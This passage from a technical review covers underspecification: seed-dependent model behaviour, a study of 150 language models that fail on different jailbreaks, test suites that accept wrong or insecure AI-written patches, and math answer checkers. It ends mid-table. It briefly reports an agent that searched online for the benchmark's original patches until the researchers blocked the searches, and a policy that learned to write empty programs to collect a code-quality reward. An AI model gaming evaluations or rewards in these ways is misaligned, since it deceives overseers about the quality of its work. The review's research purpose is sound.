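McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found even larger differences on a grammatical test. They fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The grammatical test included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model that only checks for shared words will get this wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

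These copies seem to have learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the 100 models used grammar, while others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups also lie in separate low-error regions of parameter space.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

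Statisticians had noticed much earlier that many models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He was concerned that if several models fit equally well and each gives a different account of what produced the data, an analyst has no basis for believing any one of them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the point that an analyst can't tell from the data which model generated them. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given type whose error is below some threshold.

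Two models in such a set might make the same predictions for different reasons, but their predictions can also conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures this conflict by comparing a baseline classifier $h_0$ with every classifier whose error is at most $\epsilon$ higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these competitors. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose prediction would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. On a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with $\epsilon$ at 1%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was over 17%.

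Marx and colleagues also prove that

$$\text{discrepancy}\le 2\,\mathrm{err}(h_0)+\epsilon.$$

If there are only two possible labels and two classifiers disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most $2\,\mathrm{err}(h_0)+\epsilon$. When $h_0$ is highly accurate and $\epsilon$ is small, the classifiers can disagree on only a small share of the data used to measure their accuracy.

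RLVR lacks this protection, even on its training prompts. A policy that always writes program A and one that always writes program C both pass the verifier every time, but they never produce the same program.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) distinguish underspecification from Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. Those two ideas concern data like the training data, whereas underspecification concerns models that have low error on such data but behave differently off-distribution. Teney et al. define the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that have low training and validation error but disagree with one another off-distribution, divided by the volume of all models the architecture can express. Nobody can compute this ratio directly for a large network, but the definition makes clear that a validation score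 can't select the model that will do best off-distribution without an added assumption linking validation scores to off-distribution performance.

### Reward models that agree until training begins

The neural reward models used before RLVR could be underspecified too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same held-out accuracy. For the largest models on a task about summaries, the average was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

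The differences appeared when the reward models chose among new responses. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 responses to a prompt and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Each reward model also scored the responses it picked higher than the other reward models did, and the gap was widest between models with different pretraining seeds.

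As reinforcement learning trained a policy against one reward model, the 25 models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Training pushes a policy toward responses its reward model scores highly, including those that particular model overrates, and so moves it away from the data on which the reward models had agreed.

A verifier is a fixed program with no seed, so RLVR removes this source of variation, but the policy is still a neural network with its own seeds.

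### One hundred and fifty models and their refusals

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison of policies in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They asked whether two training runs on the same data produce models that fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse.

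The researchers started with 75 publicly released one-billion-parameter models. These came from 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text), with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They gave two separate copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. For pairs of models, they then correlated these rates across the prompts.

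| Difference between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed, with the same data recipe | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training had little effect on which prompts a model failed on, but repeating the pretraining changed them almost as much as using different data did. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. When the team replaced the safety data for one recipe with data from other public sources, the gap between the two kinds of repeat stayed about the same.

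The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the intervals around these shares are wide. Still, someone who compared two recipes by testing one model from each would have reversed the order given by the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

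Testing a single model is an even less reliable way to find out which attack works best. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

Chang and colleagues stopped before any reinforcement learning because the stages they left out add no safety data, so their results do not show whether RLVR would preserve, shrink or widen the differences between models. The correlation of 0.984 is a particularly poor guide to RLVR's effect, because their post-training seed changed only the order of fixed examples, while a seed in RLVR also affects which responses the model samples and learns from. The section on math checkers covers runs that diverge during RLVR.

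Model size is another limitation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models with 14 to 410 million parameters throughout pretraining. Early in training, the predictions of copies with different seeds became less alike, even as all the copies improved. The larger models later became more alike again, while the smallest did not. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the gap between repeating safety training and repeating pretraining was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These three sizes can't establish a trend, and it would be risky to apply the exact figures to models hundreds of times larger.

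### Whether the variation is only noise

Copies of a model can differ by chance on any finite test, so researchers who run enough stress tests may find some large differences by luck. Chance explains most of the differences in ordinary test scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers 60,000 times with the same settings. After the longest training, the best copy scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of copies on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the best-scoring seed would have gained almost nothing on new images.

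Jordan's explanation is that the copies make nearly independent errors. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of copies get test image $i$ wrong, independent errors would give the test score a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of images. This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan also found that the result does not hold when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, which is the situation that stress tests create.

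The same formula gives a check on the ImageNet results. For an average accuracy $a$, the variance from independent errors can't exceed $a(1-a)/n$. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so at the 19.7% average accuracy on pixelated images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed value is 2.4 points, about thirteen times as large. For brightness, the limit is 0.22 points and the observed value is 0.3, so the evidence is much weaker.

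D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests for the same purpose. If errors fell on the copies at random, a spread as large as the one observed on ObjectNet would arise 0.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and less often for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet the figures were 20.3% and 47.4%, so the spread there is consistent with noise.

The results for skin types were less clear. Ten copies of the classifier seemed to vary more than usual on two skin types. The team shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation small samples would produce. By that comparison, the variation looked ordinary on one type (p = 0.29) and unusual on the other (p = 0.03). The team tested four types, so one result of 0.03 is only weak evidence, and the paper presents it as exploratory.

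With language models, there is also noise from sampling, since even the same model would give slightly different refusal rates if one tested it twice. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ by a measure of how repeatable each model's rates are:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

To estimate the reliability $\rho$, they correlated the rates from one half of a model's samples with those from the other half, then adjusted for the full number of samples. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.85, the reliability of all 20 samples is $2\times0.85/1.85\approx0.92$. Correcting for this reliability raises an observed correlation of 0.75 between two such models to 0.82. The figures of 0.984, 0.811 and 0.779 all include this correction, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between them.

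Errors by the automatic judge could still distort the results. It missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 0.528 to 0.278. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. By their labels, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than those from different runs. The gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 by the automatic judge's labels for the same responses. The human figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

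Chang and colleagues also repeated pretraining twice with the same seed as one of the original models. The starting parameters and the order of the data were identical, but graphics processors can add numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow during training. After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at only 0.844. Comparable models with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models that shared a pretraining run at 0.985.

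Chance produces the differences. Even the seed doesn't fully control them, so recording it would not let someone recreate the same model. But once a pretraining run has finished, its peculiarities last, and anyone using a model from that run gets the same ones every day. The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to match each of 75 models to the other model from its pretraining run without a mistake.

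### Why a handful of seeds gives only a lower bound

Suppose one training run in ten produces a certain fault. The chance that none of five runs produces it is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training a small classifier with five different seeds is affordable, but few organizations would pretrain a large language model even twice just to compare the results.

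Retraining with more seeds would still produce only part of the range of models with equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues point out that developers also choose an optimizer, a batch size, a learning rate and a way of setting the initial parameters, often for convenience. Each choice can affect which of these models training tends to produce. In the epidemic example, changing the distribution of starting values for $D$ changed the whole distribution of forecasts.

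A deliberate search can find models that repeated training would rarely or never produce. Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy for linear classifiers by searching the full set of competing models with an optimization program, and they warn that counting conflicts in a sample of models may give an underestimate. Teney and colleagues found that different starting parameters do not always lead to significantly different models. They added a penalty that pushed the models to use different features of the input. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that agreed on most training and validation examples but relied on different parts of the image.

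Copies can also share a fault, which comparing them won't reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors would cancel out. This helped, but all the reward models in a group sometimes overrated the same bad responses, such as summaries that were too long. Similarly, ten RLVR runs from one pretrained model might all write program C for `dedupe`. Comparing them would show no variation, even though the three tests also accept program A.

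## Measuring what a coding test suite leaves unchecked

If every retrained copy writes program C, which sorts its output, the fault shows up only when someone compares C with a different program. On the list `[2, 1, 2]`, for example, C's output differs from that of program A, which keeps the original order. Differential testing searches for inputs like this one, on which two programs that both pass the tests behave differently.

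Such an input proves that the tests left some behavior unchecked, but not that either program is wrong. For example, programs A and B differ on nested lists, which the task statement doesn't mention. Someone still has to judge each difference against the task's requirements.

A few random lists are enough to distinguish A from C. Large software projects are harder to test this way because random inputs rarely reach the few lines that a change affects, and some functions need a working database to run.

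### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' own

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied differential testing to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an AI tool a problem description and the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem. The tool writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes a selection of the developers' tests, including at least one that failed before the change. These tests can also be too strict and reject good patches, which a later section covers. The study used the developers' own patch as the reference for differential testing.

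The team collected all 877 accepted patches from three AI tools and first checked them against each project's existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the team ran all of the project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passed. The team repeated these tests 20 times on the developers' patch to rule out unstable ones, and ignored failures that concerned only formatting. One failing patch, for the web framework Django, changed how the project encodes session data in a way that didn't match the existing decoding function.

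To find differences that no existing test exposed, the team built a tool called PatchDiff and ran it on the same 877 patches. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the developers' patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. From this record it picks functions that the tests call directly and that either contain a change or lead to one. It keeps at most ten, starting with those closest to the change.
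3. For each of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model's task is to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts.
4. If an attempt fails to separate the patches because some of its tests fail with both, the model has up to two rounds to repair it.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that reach the changed code by some route other than the chosen function. It then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

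PatchDiff found tests that separated 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, from the reference. The developers' full test suites had caught only 45 of those 260. PatchDiff's search works better because it targets the changed code. On a subset of 133 patches, it separated 56 from the reference, while two general-purpose test generators separated none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

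One of the 260 patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy raises an error if code tries to create a point in the plane with an imaginary coordinate. In a mode where the library leaves expressions unevaluated, it also raised the error for ordinary points such as (1, 2), because Python treated the unevaluated imaginary part as true even when its value was zero. The developers' patch checks whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero, while the AI tool's patch skips the check in this mode. Both patches make (1, 2) work, and both passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test with an imaginary coordinate, for which the developers' patch raised the correct error but the AI tool's patch created the invalid point.

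### From 77 inspected patches to an error rate

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand. They read the problem description, the test results and both versions of the code, and sorted the patches like this:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 had passed the developers' full test suites. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as in the SymPy case. Six fixed only part of the problem, three added an unnecessary change that did damage, and two contained plain coding mistakes. One of those two refers to an error type that the code never defines. In Python, this causes an error only when that line runs, and no test ran it.

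The 51 undecided patches are the main reason to be careful with the figure of 29.6%, because a patch that differs from the developers' is often a legitimate alternative. One of them was for Matplotlib, a plotting library, which crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. A figure loaded from the file has a drawing surface attached with the developers' patch but not with the AI tool's. The problem description covers only saving, so it gives no basis for calling the AI tool's patch wrong.

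In 21 of the 77 cases, the AI tool's patch changed some behavior that the developers had left alone. Only 4 patches omitted a change the developers had made. A test suite written to confirm one fix is unlikely to detect extra changes elsewhere.

To estimate the error rate among all 877 patches, the team assumed that the uninspected divergent patches are wrong as often as the inspected ones:

$$260\times\frac{22}{77}\approx 74.$$

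Another 23 patches failed the developers' full test suites, although PatchDiff had found no difference in them. These bring the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. Counting them as failures would lower the tools' scores by about six percentage points on average.

A slightly different calculation gives nearly the same answer. The 68 patches that failed the full test suites are all wrong, so only the other 215 divergent patches need an estimate. Of the 66 such patches in the sample, 11 were wrong. At that rate, about 36 of the 215 are wrong, for a total of 104, or 12%.

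Sampling error alone puts the true figure between about 9% and 14%. Apart from that, the estimate of 11% is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, because it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be 31%. The estimate also assumes that a patch is correct if it passed the full test suite and PatchDiff found no difference. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model even at the time, and a stronger one might have found more differences.

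Hidden differences can also distort comparisons between tools. Two of the three tools, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, solved 60.2% and 53.0% of the tasks by the benchmark's count. Without the divergent patches, their scores are 40.8% and 38.6%, so LearnByInteract's lead shrinks from 7.2 percentage points to 2.2. Excluding every divergent patch is too harsh on both tools, because some of those patches may be correct.

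The percentages describe tools from around the start of 2025, and scores have risen a lot since. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because models had probably seen some of the tasks in training. Without repeating the comparison, we can't assume that 11% of today's accepted patches are wrong or that the problem has gone away.

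The three tools also worked without access to the tests, whereas RLVR training selects for whatever passes them. Older tools for automated program repair selected in a similar way, using the tests to search for patches. Wang and colleagues cite an inspection of 84 such patches that passed their tests, of which only 11 were correct, and another study in which most of the passing patches amounted to deleting the faulty feature. The repair tools were far cruder than language models, so these numbers don't apply to language models.

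### EvalPlus and mutation testing

Researchers had already found the same weakness in tests for short functions. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the standard benchmark for code generation for years but had only a handful of tests per task. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which added about 80 times as many. A language model wrote some initial inputs, a program varied them without changing their types, and a trusted solution supplied the expected outputs. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

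Scores on the extended benchmark, HumanEval+, are now also close to the maximum. The two strongest models in Kadam's main experiment solved about 96% of its tasks on the first attempt, and some of the tasks were probably in their training data. EvalPlus is therefore mostly of historical interest for ranking models, but its method of producing extra inputs is still useful.

EvalPlus varies the inputs to a program. Mutation testing, an idea from the 1970s, varies the program instead. A tool takes a correct program, makes many copies with one small change in each, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant, and if every test passes, the mutant has survived. Here are five mutants of program A, run against the three tests for `dedupe`:

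| Change to program A | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `not in` becomes `in` | always returns an empty list | killed |
| `out.append(x)` becomes `out.insert(0, x)` | reverses the order | killed |
| the `if` line disappears | keeps all repeats | killed |
| `not in out` becomes `not in out[-1:]` | removes a repeat only if it directly follows the item it repeats | survives |
| `return out` becomes `return list(out)` | none | survives |

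The last mutant behaves exactly like program A, so no test on return values could kill it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}=\frac{3}{5-1}=75\%.$$

Mutation testing is more informative than the older practice of counting the lines that tests execute. The second test alone runs every line of program A, so the suite has full line coverage. But the surviving fourth mutant shows that the suite has no test with a list in which an item repeats later, after some other item.

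A tester could add `dedupe([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2]`. The fourth mutant returns `[1, 2, 1]` and fails, which brings the score to 100%. But program C still passes all four tests, because the first occurrences in the new list are also in ascending order. A test with the input `[2, 1, 2]` would have killed the mutant and also failed C, but the mutation score is 100% with either test.

A mutation score therefore measures how sensitive a test suite is to small changes in one correct program. People who use it assume that tests which catch small slips will also catch larger mistakes. That is often reasonable, but program C differs from A in its approach to the task, not by a small slip. One-line changes to a correct solution don't represent well the errors a model makes when it chooses a wrong approach or misunderstands the request.

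The mutation score counts all mutants equally, however likely a model is to make each mistake, so it is not a probability of failure and has the same weakness as a raw count of accepted programs. It also does not measure how often a surviving fault would matter to users. Measuring that requires tests drawn at random from real inputs. Deciding whether a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program usually takes human work, because no program can decide this in every case.

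### Behavior that return values don't reveal

More inputs won't expose every difference. Here is a fifth program for `dedupe`:

```python
def dedupe(items):                      # program E
    out = []
    while items:
        x = items.pop(0)
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Program E returns the same list as program A on every possible input, but it also empties the caller's list, because `items.pop(0)` removes each item from it. Someone who uses E to remove the repeats from a customer list will find the original list empty afterward. The tests don't detect this because they never check the input list after the function runs. Testing every possible input wouldn't detect it either if the tests compared only return values.

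To catch E, a test also has to check the input list after the call. Tests likewise need separate checks for a program's effect on files and databases, its speed, the outside code it relies on, its readability and its resistance to attack. Of these, researchers have studied security most, largely because they can write tests for it.

### Security tests alongside functional tests

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 small coding tasks in five programming languages. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. Each task has functional tests and separate security tests. Like the functional tests, the security tests check return values, but they also check running time, invalid memory access and unwanted changes to data.

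Each task also has at least two reference solutions, including one that passes both sets of tests and one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. This pair proves that, on each task, functional tests alone would give a secure and an insecure program the same reward. It also proves that code for the task can be both working and secure.

Two measures summarize the results. Let $F$ be the share of generated programs that pass the functional tests and $S$ the share that pass both sets. Then

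$$\text{gap}=F-S,\qquad \text{insecure share of working code}=\frac{F-S}{F}.$$

For GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, $F$ was 80.8% and $S$ was 50.2%. The gap was 30.6 percentage points, so 38% of the working programs were insecure.

A model with a higher functional score can be less secure. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the functional tests (70.7% against 69.0%) but slightly lower when security counted as well (35.3% against 38.1%).

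Measuring functionality and security on separate tasks can also mislead. Peng and colleagues tested a model that earlier researchers had trained to write secure code. On separate benchmarks, it had appeared to gain security without losing ability. On the tasks in CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, which these tasks require.

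The programs in CWEval are single functions. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' requests. They combined 28 applications with 14 software frameworks to make 392 tasks. They then attacked every program that passed the functional tests, and succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, for about 60% of tasks, while o3-mini wrote the most that were both working and secure, for 35% of tasks.

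A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that passes every security test may still have flaws the tests missed. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure. Vero and colleagues also searched stored files and databases for passwords and other sensitive data that a program had saved without protection, a side effect that its responses to users wouldn't reveal.

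### Coding agents in real projects

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for coding agents, which are language models that can search a project, edit its files and run its code. Vibe coding means letting an agent write software from plain-language requests with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, first appeared in December 2025, and its current version has 186 tasks from open-source projects.

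To build a task, the researchers started with a vulnerability that a project's developers had repaired. They went back to the version just before the repair and had an agent remove the vulnerable feature. Another agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The functional tests came from the older version, and the security tests came from the repair. A task qualified only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. The researchers also revised security tests that only one specific solution could pass, so that other secure solutions could pass too.

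The best system on functional tests was Claude 4 Sonnet working through SWE-agent, a program that connects a language model to a code project. It produced working solutions to 57.0% of the tasks (about 106) and working, secure solutions to 11.8% (about 22), so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

In one of these solutions, a password-checking function always gave the right answer but finished sooner in some cases than in others, and the difference could reveal which usernames exist. Like program E, the function would pass any test that checks only return values.

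Warning the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told it which type of weakness each task involved, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share with a working solution, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When they asked it to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the shares were 14.5% and 50.0%.

Models are also hard to rank by the share of their working code that is insecure, because each model solves different tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared four models on the tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest working solutions overall, was secure on 30.4% of these tasks, Kimi K2 on 22.0%, Gemini 3 Pro on 21.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.3%.

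The 79.3% figure does not apply to coding in general, because every task in SusVibes comes from a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely. The selection rule guarantees that an insecure version passes the functional tests, so by the same measure the human developers' earlier versions were insecure 100% of the time. CWEval and BaxBench also chose tasks with a known security risk. A request to sort a list or reformat a report would rarely produce an exploitable program. These benchmarks show how much a functional test suite can miss where security matters, but they don't measure how often that happens on an average request.

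Scores on SusVibes may also be too high if the evaluation let agents look up the developers' solutions online instead of writing their own. *SecureVibe* (2026), which trained models to write more secure code, reports that its agent often searched for the original patches until the researchers blocked these searches.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined deployed applications rather than benchmark tasks and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. It rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The 91.0% figure is not comparable with the benchmarks' per-task rates, because a large application offers many opportunities for a mistake. If an application had 20 independent parts, each with an 11% chance of containing a vulnerability, it would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one.

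### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, used the CWEval tasks to test 32 models from seven families across three generations, analyzing 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest large model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first large model did. Every family also significantly narrowed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure, either with one attempt per task or with 50, but none closed it. With one attempt, the gap for the newest large models ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

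OpenAI's gap fell from about 30 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, and was 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's gap hardly changed between its first and its newest large model, but the gap is a poor measure of Google's progress because the newest model also wrote much more working code. The share of working code that was insecure fell by about a third, as the table shows. The last two columns for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from rounded figures.

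| Benchmark and model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Gap (points) | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 80.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 38% |
| CWEval, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 45% |
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 66 | 28 | 30% |
| SusVibes, Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-agent | 37.1 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 65% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0 | 11.8 | 45.2 | 79% |

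In more recent tests of current models on SusVibes, Kadam found that the best agents produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. This is a share of all tasks, so it is comparable to Claude 4 Sonnet's gap of 45.2 points, not to the 79%, which is a share of working solutions. If an agent wrote working code for 80% of tasks, and that code was insecure on 40% of all tasks, half of its working code would be insecure. That would be an improvement on 79%, even though the gap would have fallen only from 45.2 to 40 points.

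Santos de Moura and colleagues dispute two conclusions of an earlier, similar study: that models were becoming smarter but not safer, and that only companies with closed models were making progress. The earlier study followed only one family of openly released models, Meta's Llama. In the newer study, all five open families narrowed the gap, and the newest large Google model, which is closed, had about as wide a gap as Llama.

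Averages can also hide weaknesses that persist or get worse. Two types of weakness remained in nearly all the working code of almost every model, old or new, even though avoiding them takes only one extra step. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the team examined most closely. A developer who upgraded because the functional score had improved would not have known this. Some weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, so the results for individual weaknesses are much less certain than the overall trend.

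The trend may overstate the improvement, because the tasks have been public since early 2025 and newer models may have trained on them. The comparisons also can't show whether RLVR with functional tests made security better or worse, because successive models also differ in size, data and other training.

### Knowing a check and writing it

A model might leave out a security check because it doesn't know the check is needed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, tested this explanation on network software, including DNS resolvers, which look up the network address for a name such as example.org. They first asked each model which security checks a resolver needs, then had the same model write a resolver as a coding agent.

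The setup resembled a coding task in RLVR. The agent received written specifications and a few functional tests, and it had up to three rounds to repair its program if a test failed. None of the tests contained an attack, but the researchers then ran attacks against the finished program.

When asked, 13 of the 14 models that wrote a resolver had named one check that none of their 42 programs included. The security specification hadn't mentioned it either. When the researchers added it, the corresponding attack succeeded 34% of the time instead of 100%, and the programs' other defenses stayed the same.

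The models could describe the check, so they didn't omit it out of ignorance. Neither the specification nor the tests required it, so by the standards the agent had, a program without it was as good as one with it. The specification made a large difference even though the tests still didn't cover the check. With the full security specification, the median model's programs resisted at least 96% of attacks on three other kinds of network software, but 15% of attacks on its DNS programs succeeded.

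The result shows that asking a model about security is a poor substitute for attacking the programs it writes. In 22 of the 26 cases where a program lacked a check, the model had named that check. The result concerns only one omitted check in one kind of program, so it doesn't show that knowledge never matters.

### Dependencies, efficiency and style

Most programs depend on libraries written by other people. A functional test checks whether a library loads and returns the right values, but not whether it is well maintained, licensed for the intended use or used safely. If a solution to `dedupe` downloaded a large package to do the work of five lines of code, it would pass all three tests wherever that package was available.

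The choice of library also affects security, because models often do whatever the available tools make easiest when the tests leave a choice open. In the programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues collected, models failed to verify digital signatures properly in 73% of the working Go programs for this task but only 4% of the working Python programs. Only the Python library requires the programmer to state which verification method to accept. Python programs did worse at reading a common type of data file, which was unsafe in 80% of working Python programs and in none of the working JavaScript programs, because the JavaScript library is safe by default.

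Tests can check speed, but usually only through a time limit. Any program that finishes within the limit gets full reward, whether it takes a tenth of the time or nearly all of it. Kadam cites an older benchmark on which GPT-4's programs took about three times as long as human solutions, and finds little sign of improvement since. Across 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not faster code.

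Running time is a noisy measure of a program's speed. According to one study in Kadam's review, the running time of the same program varied by about 12% between runs, while the number of instructions it executed varied by only 0.03%. A reward based on small differences in running time would therefore partly reflect chance.

Style is harder to measure. Programs that count suspicious patterns in code give some indication, and one early study found style or maintenance problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. Kadam also cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in ordinary open-source projects, and in most cases it became more verbose and less well organized as they extended it. Tests run after each step would not detect this decline until the code became so tangled that something broke.

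People disagree about what counts as readable code, and automatic measures don't always match human judgments. In Kadam's experiments, two human raters agreed only moderately. In one study that the review cites, a language model's ratings of Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Kadam's own automatic judge did much better, at 0.67.

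Scores for style also mean little unless the code works. One maintainability index gave a perfect score to output that was effectively empty. In another study, researchers trained a policy with a reward for code quality alone, without testing whether the code worked, and the policy learned to write empty programs and comments.

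## Measuring what a math answer checker leaves unchecked

Most math problems used in RLVR have a single answer, so an answer checker, unlike a test suite, leaves no inputs untested. It can still fail to recognize a correct answer, which a model may write in many ways, and it does not check the reasoning behind the answer.

### From a response to a verdict

A rule-based checker works in three steps:

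1. *Extraction* finds the answer in the response. The checker for the baker problem takes the last number. Others look for a box drawn around the answer with a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.
2. *Normalization* removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or the comma in 12,000.
3. *Comparison* decides whether the result equals the label. The checker can compare the two texts character by character, compare their numerical values within some tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions such as $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are equal.

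A mistake at any step can make the checker reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. A textual comparison rejects 0.5 if the label is 1/2. A numerical comparison accepts it, but needs some tolerance for rounded answers like 0.3333. Any tolerance also accepts some wrong answers.

### An audit by type of answer

Measuring a checker's errors normally requires someone to decide which responses are right. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by starting from correct labels and rewriting them. Rejecting a rewrite that can't change the meaning, such as adding a period at the end, is a false negative, and accepting one that changes the value is a false positive. Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 labels and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which were different settings of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face.

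| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict (crash or timeout) | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
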